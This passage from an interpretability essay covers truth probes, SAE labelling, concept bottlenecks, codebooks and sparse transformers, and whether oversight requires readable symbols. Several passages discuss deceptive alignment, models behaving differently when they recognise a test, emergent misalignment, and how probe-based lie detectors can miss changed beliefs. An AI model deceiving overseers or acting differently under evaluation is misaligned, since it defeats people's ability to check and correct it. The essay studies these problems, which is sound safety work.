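Explicit fiction had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after the model supplied a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and only somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. But in a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as Gemma played each side. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. The effect was a little weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

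### A change of meaning or a change of judgement

These results don't yet show that the direction changed its meaning. A thermometer measures the same thing in winter and summer, although its readings differ. If the direction represents what the model currently treats as true, perhaps on behalf of a character, its readings should change when the model comes to treat something else as true. The label "factual" would then have been slightly wrong from the start. The model's answers support this interpretation, since they changed along with the readings. The general questions also support it. If the direction itself had reversed, the readings for sound in a vacuum should have reversed too, but they didn't.

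Earlier work also fits the reply. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a statement that the children are wet. Truth probes generally responded to the premise, as they should if they track a judgement that takes context into account. When the researchers moved the premise's activation along the truth direction, the probe's reading for the later statement also changed, so the direction seems to play a part in the inference. However, the readings often also changed when the premise was irrelevant or consisted of random characters, which should not affect a sensible judgement.

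One can tell a change of judgement from a change of meaning by fitting a new probe in the new situation, using statements whose truth is not in dispute. If the new probe finds much the same direction as the old one, the direction has probably kept its meaning. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made this comparison in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* for models that play historical figures. They collected false statements that a figure would have believed, such as the belief of Darwin's contemporaries that an aether transmits light. Their scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1.

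When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as that character, but its truth readings changed little. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on in-character self-descriptions, raised these readings by 0.124. It also rotated the truth direction further, to an average cosine of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after the simpler fine-tuning.

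After this training, the new probe gave lower readings for modern truths that the character would have rejected. The original probe did not detect this change, even though the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Someone who kept using the original probe would have concluded that the model's view of these truths had not changed.

An old probe can still work after a rotation. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. It also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58, but the original probe showed the resulting shift towards false claims about historical atrocities at least as clearly as the new one.

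Prompted role-play had surprisingly little effect here, given that replayed conversations reversed the readings in Gemma. The models and topics were different, and a long conversation may have more influence than a description of a character. Sturgeon and colleagues also read the activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer. This difference in position is probably not the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the model's own turn. The form of the prompt can matter, though. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking a model whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting it, changes the geometry of truth probes.

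Researchers can also check whether the network still uses the direction in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues tested a related direction, read just before the answer, that predicts whether the right answer is yes. With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. For questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation.

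The reversal is hard to explain as a change in the model's judgement about chakras, because that alone wouldn't turn a push towards yes into a push towards no. The reversal is the study's best evidence that a direction can change its meaning within a conversation. But it comes from one topic and a different direction from the one in the main experiments, and the mechanism is unknown.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the direction changed its meaning or the model changed its judgement. For example, a lie detector that raises an alarm whenever a model asserts something it represents as false would not raise an alarm in the chakras conversation in either case.

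### When a prompt gives words a new role

A prompt can also change what a familiar word stands for. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid and produced a sequence by repeatedly moving from one word to a neighbouring one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this sequence. As it got longer, the words' average activation vectors came to form the shape of the grid.

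They measured the arrangement with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. In a version with the words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" had similar vectors in layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By layer 26 their vectors were on opposite sides, matching the words' positions on the ring.

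"Apple" takes on a new meaning in such a prompt, where it stands for a place on the ring. But its vector also changes, so the experiment doesn't show one activation state with two meanings. When Park and colleagues used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the calendar circle remained in the two directions along which the vectors varied most, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. The old directions could have kept their meaning while others took on the new one. This is still a problem for a researcher who relies on a dictionary learned from ordinary text, because it may have no entry for a place on a ring that exists only in one prompt.

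### What the rest of the network does with a unit

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use. If the same is true of features, we have to look at what the network does with a feature as well as the texts that activate it. In small Pythia models, for example, some SAE latents seem to record whether a noun is singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, where the model needs that information to choose the verb form. But someone who looked only at the passages that activate these latents most strongly would give many of them a narrower label.

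Two labels for the same latent could both be right. A latent might respond most strongly to plural nouns in legal documents. The part of the network that chooses verbs may use it only as a sign of the plural, while another part uses it as a sign of legal language. For the latent to have a fixed meaning, one label would have to make sense of both uses, and neither "plural" nor "legal language" does.

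Some of a network's states may stand for nothing in the text. A program that repeats an instruction ten times keeps a counter, which may correspond to nothing in its input or output. If a network has such a counter, the passages that activate it may appear to have nothing in common, and its purpose would be clear only to someone who understood the procedure it belongs to.

Conversely, a state can carry clear information that the network fails to use. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grid experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably continued a walk placed at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though their vectors reflected the grid at least as well. The paper calls a representation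 inert in a context if one can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

They also showed the models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as naming the word two places further down the grid. The models got only about 40 percent right on a four-by-four grid. Some got more than 75 percent right when the prompt stated the words' coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests the models didn't fully carry the structure over to the new task.

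If meaning depends on use, these vectors represent the grid when the model continues the walk, but only weakly or not at all when it has to apply a rule. A probe would find the grid in both of Lepori and colleagues' next-word conditions, so it would not detect this difference.

### From one network to another

Haugeland's symbols need not keep their meaning from one system to the next, but labels would be much more useful if they did. The individual numbers in an activation vector can't be used to compare meanings across networks, because each network has its own activation space. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed instead that a state's content depends on its position relative to the network's other states, a view known as state-space semantics.

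Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this relies on an account of similarity of meaning that nobody has. Grindrod (2026) summarises the difficulty in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. We can easily measure how close two words are within one space, but the same words may be far apart in another, and we need a reason to prefer one of the spaces. Distances within a space also don't give us a way to compare a word in one space with a word in another.

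Grindrod and two co-authors had replied in earlier work that two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. The spaces can still have different axes, and even different numbers of dimensions. This view is a form of holism, which holds that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words.

Neighbours may not be enough to fix every meaning. If the days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, we could move every label on by one day without changing the distances between them. To tell Monday from Tuesday, we would need their relations to other words, such as "weekend". As we add words, fewer labellings will fit, just as each further line of Haugeland's cipher rules out more schemes.

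An SAE rebuilds a word's vector by adding up features, which seems to support a simpler account, in which words get their meanings from a common stock of parts. "King" might consist of features for being male, royal, a leader and the head of a family. If so, we could compare two networks by their features and ignore the relations between words.

Grindrod replies that parts of a vector need not be parts of a meaning. We could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips and rebuild many words from shared strips, but we would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean. Fodor raised an older objection. If being coloured is part of the meaning of "red", we should be able to remove that part and keep the rest, but what remains doesn't seem to be a meaning. Features that come in degrees make the problem worse, since it is unclear what "king" would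 mean with half as much royalty.

Actual features don't look like basic meanings either. In a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Grindrod's random sample included features for salt, air conditioning, the phrase "working on" and video compression standards. For the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*, a small model's dictionary gave four main features. The one that contributes the most responds to forms of "grow", while another responds to words ending in "-ing". Grindrod concludes that features belong alongside words in the same web of relations and are not the parts of word meanings. McCoy and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they concern how words combine into sentences and expressions, not whether the meanings of single words have parts.

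Grindrod acknowledges a difficulty with the proposal. Activation space is continuous, so there is always another direction between two features, and a web of relations can't have a node for every direction. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the space must be at least partly discrete. This answer is based on an intuition about meaning rather than a measurement. The experiments on weekdays support it, but character counts vary smoothly, so a web with separate nodes would represent them badly.

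Even if holism is right, it doesn't guarantee that two networks share a vocabulary. A feature's neighbours in the two networks can match closely or only partly, so its meaning would be the same only to some degree. A researcher would have to compare the neighbours before applying a label from one network to the other.

### Who assigns the meaning

The latents in a network have numerical values, and whoever interprets the network adds the labels. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan takes a similar view of neuroscience. She holds that the vehicles of representation are real, but that their contents are a gloss that theorists add to help explain an ability. When a frog flicks out its tongue, a state in its brain might represent a fly or a small dark moving thing. "Fly" is the better choice for explaining how the frog lives in its environment, and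 "small dark moving thing" for explaining how its vision works.

However, theorists can't assign contents arbitrarily. To interpret a system's states as share prices, they have to show that the states track share prices. Egan adds that a content can serve as a placeholder while a theory is incomplete and guide the search for the mechanism. Most labels in interpretability are placeholders of this kind.

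Language models write most of these labels, because a dictionary may have millions of latents. Software collects passages in which a latent is active, and a model describes what they have in common. Some versions also show the model which next words the latent makes more likely. To score the description, a model uses it to predict where the latent is active in other passages.

The scoring can take several forms. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, the model only picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A high score shows that a description predicts activity, but none of these methods tests what the latent does to the network's output.

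A description can also score well when the network has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues saw with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Heap, Lawson and colleagues had already examined this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights, then used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest.

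The scores did fall to nearly chance in a control where each text token had a new random embedding every time it appeared. This suggests why a random network can do so well. If "salt" always enters with the same embedding, even random layers will produce recognisable vectors for it, and "the word salt" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few text tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract, but the scores don't capture this difference.

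In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but restricted what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. Another let them move only while their cosine with the starting value was at least 0.8. A third fixed the encoder's directions at random values. These restricted SAEs reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did about as well in tests of whether latents can be used to edit particular facts, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

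The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction move by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even when the directions are completely fixed, the encoder can learn to respond to a coherent set of texts. The label then describes those texts, but the direction it is attached to is arbitrary, so a good score is not evidence that the network uses that direction.

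### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Labels can also be wrong about latents that do affect the output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 latents per layer. A layer 18 latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely about coffee. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

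Another latent, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee". It responded to both "coffee shop" and "coffin" because it detected the token "coff". The researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the latent suppressed it used words such as "casket". A latent for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography.

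Ronge and colleagues chose a few examples, so we can't tell how common such mistakes are. But the coffin example shows that an intervention can be consistent with the wrong label. If they had suppressed the latent only in sentences about coffee, the model would presumably have avoided the word "coffee", and the label would have looked correct. They found the mistake by using a sentence for which "references to coffee" and "words beginning with coff" predict different results.

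Haugeland's test of an interpretation is stricter than a score for each label. Each label for a random network may predict when its latent is active, but the network's output is gibberish, so the labels can't make sense of what it does. Suppose a latent in a trained network is active on both "coffee" and "coffin". If we labeled it "references to coffee", we would have to read a passage about a funeral as partly about coffee, whereas "words beginning with coff" makes sense of both uses. Checking every latent like this would be an enormous job, and it would still leave out how the latents work together. To test the labels as an interpretation of the whole network, researchers would have to use them together to predict what it will do with new inputs, then check those predictions.

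## Networks built from discrete or labelled units

Researchers have to work out labels for a network's units after training because nobody decided beforehand what the units should mean. Designers can instead assign meanings to units (concept bottlenecks), make the network choose its states from a finite list (codebooks), or remove most of its connections so that each unit is easier to follow (sparse weights).

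### Units with assigned meanings

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part scores the input on each concept in a list that people have chosen, and the other computes the answer from those scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends treatment for cancer patients from biopsies. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. A doctor who disagrees with the model's grade can correct the score and get a new recommendation.

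Training such a model takes data with labels for the concepts as well as the answers. If both parts train together, the loss is

loss = λL_c + L_y

where L_c measures errors in the concepts, L_y measures errors in the answers, and λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The labels determine what each unit should respond to, but they don't limit what else it can convey. A score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the second part of the model can make use of every decimal place. Suppose the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list of concepts, and the biopsy contains subtle signs of it. The model could learn these scores for tumour grade:

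| Tumour grade | Has the cancer spread? | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 0.81 | 1 |
| High | Yes | 0.83 | 1 |
| Low | No | 0.11 | 0 |
| Low | Yes | 0.13 | 0 |

A doctor would take both 0.81 and 0.83 to mean "probably high grade", but the last digit also encodes whether the cancer has spread, with 1 for no and 3 for yes. This extra information hardly affects L_c. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which gives 0.211 for 0.81 and 0.186 for 0.83. If the extra information improves the recommendations, training will favour encoding it in the scores, which researchers call leakage.

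Leakage also makes corrections unsafe. If a doctor changes the second patient's grade to low by replacing 0.83 with 0.11, the last digit changes too, and the model treats the cancer as if it hasn't spread.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the message. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the original scores give about the answer beyond what the rounded scores give. If the treatment depends only on whether the cancer has spread, and it has spread in half the patients at each grade, the leakage is exactly one bit. Rounding reduces the leakage to zero but lowers the model's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

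Leakage can occur even when the concept scores aren't trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no fours or fives, so the correct labels were always "no" and carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network nevertheless used the scores to tell odd digits from even ones with 69 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The scores reflected how much each image looked like a four or a five, which happened to help distinguish odd digits from even ones.

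Leakage gets worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. When one of these is positive and the other isn't, the answer depends on the third. A network given the true labels for the two concepts scored 0.875, the highest score those labels allow, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two units must also have conveyed information about the third number.

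*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding worked as intended on artificial data, lowering accuracy to near 50 percent. But many rounded units together can still carry hidden information. Ten of them have 1,024 possible patterns, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

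A rounded concept therefore has a definite type by construction, and its strength can't affect anything later in the model. It also has an assigned meaning, although researchers still have to check that the model's use of it matches that meaning. Many designers don't accept the loss of accuracy. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept with a whole vector instead of one number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage and can make them less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs let information bypass the concepts, and that removing the bypass can make the answers substantially worse.

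### A language model with 33,000 concepts

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several concept bottlenecks for text, including some that classify documents using concepts proposed by a language model. A model that writes text on any subject needs a much longer list of concepts. Guide Labs built such a list into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls it the first inherently interpretable language model.

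Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how software tagged more than a trillion text tokens with over 33,000 concepts, which a language model had named. To check the names, Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of passages with a given tag and had them rate how well the name fitted. The names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. But when people saw the words without a name, they found a recognisable concept in only 55 percent of cases.

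Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last layer and its output. The module splits the final activation vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for labelled concepts, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The vector u is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learned, and ε is the remainder. The output depends linearly on the sum of these three terms, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a given word. In an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the top contributors included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

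Since ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h, and everything in h still reaches the output when the model runs, so this isn't really a bottleneck. During training, Guide Labs discouraged the model from relying on ε by randomly dropping parts of it. In the finished model, the concepts, including the unlabelled ones, account for 87.6 percent of the contributions to the output. Removing ε would have raised this to 100 percent, but Guide Labs kept ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

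The labelled concepts can also leak, because their scores are not rounded. To prevent this, Guide Labs replaced the model's own scores with the tags from the training data, every time at first and later half the time. This left less room for the scores to carry other information. Over the last 150 billion tokens of training, however, the company phased out the replacement so that the model would learn to work without tags. None of the company's four interpretability metrics measures leakage directly, so we don't know how much there is.

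A labelled direction also doesn't automatically control the model's behaviour. At the end of the main training run, many of the rarer concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly Guide Labs added their directions to the activations. The company then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes, which improved the results.

The labels apply only to the last step of the computation. Everything before the concept module works with ordinary activations, and Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. *Gated Concept Adapters* puts concept units at several layers, but the network learns them itself, so researchers again have to find out what they mean afterwards.

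### Entries from a finite list

A codebook is a learned list of vectors, called codes, that gives a network definite types without assigning them meanings. When a part of the network produces an activation vector, the codebook replaces it with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to trained transformers and then trained the models further.

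Suppose a codebook contains (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), and k is 1. The toy activation (2, 1, 2) has cosines of 0.93, 0.33 and 0.13 with these codes, so the codebook replaces it with (0.6, 0, 0.8). Amplifying the bridge direction gives (8, 1, 10), which the codebook replaces with the same code. Later layers therefore receive the same vector whether the bridge direction was weak or strong.

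Codebooks meet Haugeland's requirement of definite types wherever the network has them. An activation may lie almost halfway between two codes, but the codebook always passes on an exact copy of one or the other. An SAE only describes a network that still uses its original activations, whereas a network with codebooks has to use the codes themselves.

Tamkin and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on sequences from an artificial system to see what the codes would represent. The system had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and could move from each state to only ten others. The models received the sequences one digit at a time, so they had to infer the system's current state. The table shows how often the sequences generated by the models followed the system's rules.

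| Location of codebooks | Codes in each codebook | Codes used at once | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention | 2,000 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 10,000 | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 2,000 | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 20,000 | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 20,000 | 128 | 95.8% |

In the strictest version, the one with 63.7 percent valid moves, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but the model had separate codes for the 100 states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. They had to change the codes in several MLP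 layers to do this, so no single code stood for the state throughout the network.

This version's low accuracy isn't surprising, because choosing one of 10,000 codes conveys only about 13 bits, while 128 activations stored with four bits each can convey up to 512. Using more codes at once restores the accuracy, but a reader then has to interpret up to 128 codes together. The codebook also just adds the codes up. Unlike a sentence, the sum doesn't record how its parts are arranged, so Haugeland's condition on combination remains open.

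The largest model in the study had 410 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. One version had codebooks on its attention parts, with eight codes active at a time. Its MLP parts had no codebooks, so their outputs could still vary continuously. This version predicted the next token correctly 46.7 percent of the time, down from 50.5 percent without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did equally well as the codebook version.

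Researchers interpreted codes in the language models by looking at the passages that used them, as they do with SAE latents. Some codes responded to months or to negative emotions, and activating codes for dragons made a model write about dragons. A code is either on or off, so it has no weak activations that a label could fail to describe. But a code that responds to both "coffee" and "coffin" would still be easy to mislabel.

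### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the connections between units instead of the units' values. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

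They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average values. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

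One model closes strings with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer has one unit that is active at any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the circuit's nine.

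Sparse weights help with Haugeland's conditions mainly because they leave so few connections that a researcher can list every part of the network that uses a unit and check whether one meaning fits every use. They don't guarantee that such a meaning exists, and Gao and colleagues found that units in more complicated circuits often still had several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a similar idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

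Sparse weights don't guarantee definite types either. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the activity of a unit that detects opening brackets over the text so far, and a later attention head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. For example, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model would probably treat the list as flat.

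Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the circuit passed a demanding test by predicting errors on new inputs. Yet the unit for nesting depth is not a Haugeland symbol, because its meaning depends on its strength.

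The team also tested whether the units could be on-or-off by forcing each unit in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring how much worse the model did. This often worked, but not for every task. Some units had three meaningful values, for being outside a list, inside one list or inside two, and the values of others grew steadily over the length of the text. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made the units easier to reduce to two values, but it also made the circuits larger. Designs that better meet the condition of definite type may therefore meet the condition of fixed meaning less well.

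### The cost in performance and computing

Sparse models need by far the most computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability. Most of their weights are zero, but chips can't take full advantage of this because they are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. The team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest models, and suggest building a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020.

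Guide Labs reports a much smaller drop in performance. It trained smaller models with and without the concept module and found that the drop didn't grow with compute. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how much a strict bottleneck would reduce performance, because those models could also pass information through the remainder ε.

Steerling-8B is the largest of the models described here, and it is still weak. It scored 46.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 44.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 63.7 and 67.5 percent. Some of this gap is due to training, since Guide Labs estimates that its comparison models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The strongest current models score above 90 percent on both tests. They can also finish software tasks that would take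 a skilled person a day, while Steerling-8B solved 8.5 percent of the short programming problems in a standard test.

Designers may not have to rebuild a strong model to get some of the benefit. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer transformer, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change for another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that a sparse model could cover only a narrow but important part of a stronger model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take far less computing than explaining all of the stronger model's behaviour.

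## Whether interpretability can require symbols

Some people may not be satisfied with a readable account of one narrow part of a model's behaviour. They might assume symbols in order to interpret a network at all, judge methods by whether they find them, or forbid the deployment of networks that have none. One short argument could support all of these demands:

1. To oversee a system, people have to read what it represents.
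2. To read it, they need units that they can identify again and that keep one meaning.
3. So people can't oversee a network that has no such units, or oversee any network with a method that doesn't find them.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion about methods is too strong, because an overseer can combine several methods. The premises are also open to doubt.

### Whether overseers have to look inside

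One argument for looking inside a network is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It may go by the ears or by the pupils, and if every cat in the test has both pointed ears and slit pupils, its answers will be the same either way. Testing it on a dog with pointed ears would show which feature it uses. But with a language model, testers may not think of the input that would distinguish the possible mechanisms, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

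Testers can often find the cause of a behaviour by making small changes to the input. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this. An investigating model looks for odd behaviour in another model's answers, then edits the prompts to find what makes it stop. For example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 answers. The original names had caused the mistake, and the investigator found this without using the model's activations. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars.

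Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading activations would help. A predicting model received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of them did better than the version without these tools. The result was the same with predictors from three model families, and after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve how the tools were used. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other.

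This is weaker evidence against looking inside than it seems. The experiment covered only behaviours that can be explained by editing prompts, which require no other tool. It also excluded interventions on the activations, since these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues think the result matters mainly as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. No clean edit to the prompt can answer that. So the premise that overseers must read what a system represents doesn't always hold, but it is plausible for cases like this one.

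### Readings with a stated scope

Haugeland's cipher provides the best defence of the second premise. The true scheme was convincing only because its table stayed the same from line to line. Similarly, if a unit's meaning can change without notice, an auditor can't check an earlier reading, compare two audits or set an alarm.

A reading needs some constancy, but only over the cases where people rely on it. A probe for factuality may be reliable for general questions at one layer of one model, even if it fails on questions about consciousness after a long conversation about it. Users who know these limits can still read the probe.

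We can state the scope of a reading only if we are clear about the evidence for it. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question, using refusal as an example.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An activation predicts whether the model refuses | Whether the model represents refusal there |
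| Intervention | Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new ways of getting round refusals |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model granted, a particular change would have made it refuse | Whether the same change works for other requests |

Automatic labels for SAE latents rest on observation alone. Joshi and colleagues also stress that evidence may fit several hypotheses. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, what researchers can say about a representation depends on which tests they have tried.

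Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depend on this one. Language models can also compensate when a researcher removes an attention component, to an extent that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

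Researchers can meet these standards without definite types. They could show, for instance, that a position on a curve represents the number of characters in a line, that moving the activation along the curve changes where the model breaks the line, and that this holds for a certain kind of text.

The weakness of such readings is that somebody has to notice when an input falls outside their scope. Overseers most need a reliable reading when a model is in an unusual situation, but that is where researchers are least likely to have tested the reading. A unit with the same meaning everywhere would remove this problem, but researchers would still have to test whether its meaning held in those unusual situations.

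### Descriptions in ordinary language

A more radical alternative is to have a language model describe a whole activation vector in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study to do this together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. They measure success by the share of variance explained:

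share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here, h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average of all the vectors. The share is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. For three Claude models, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

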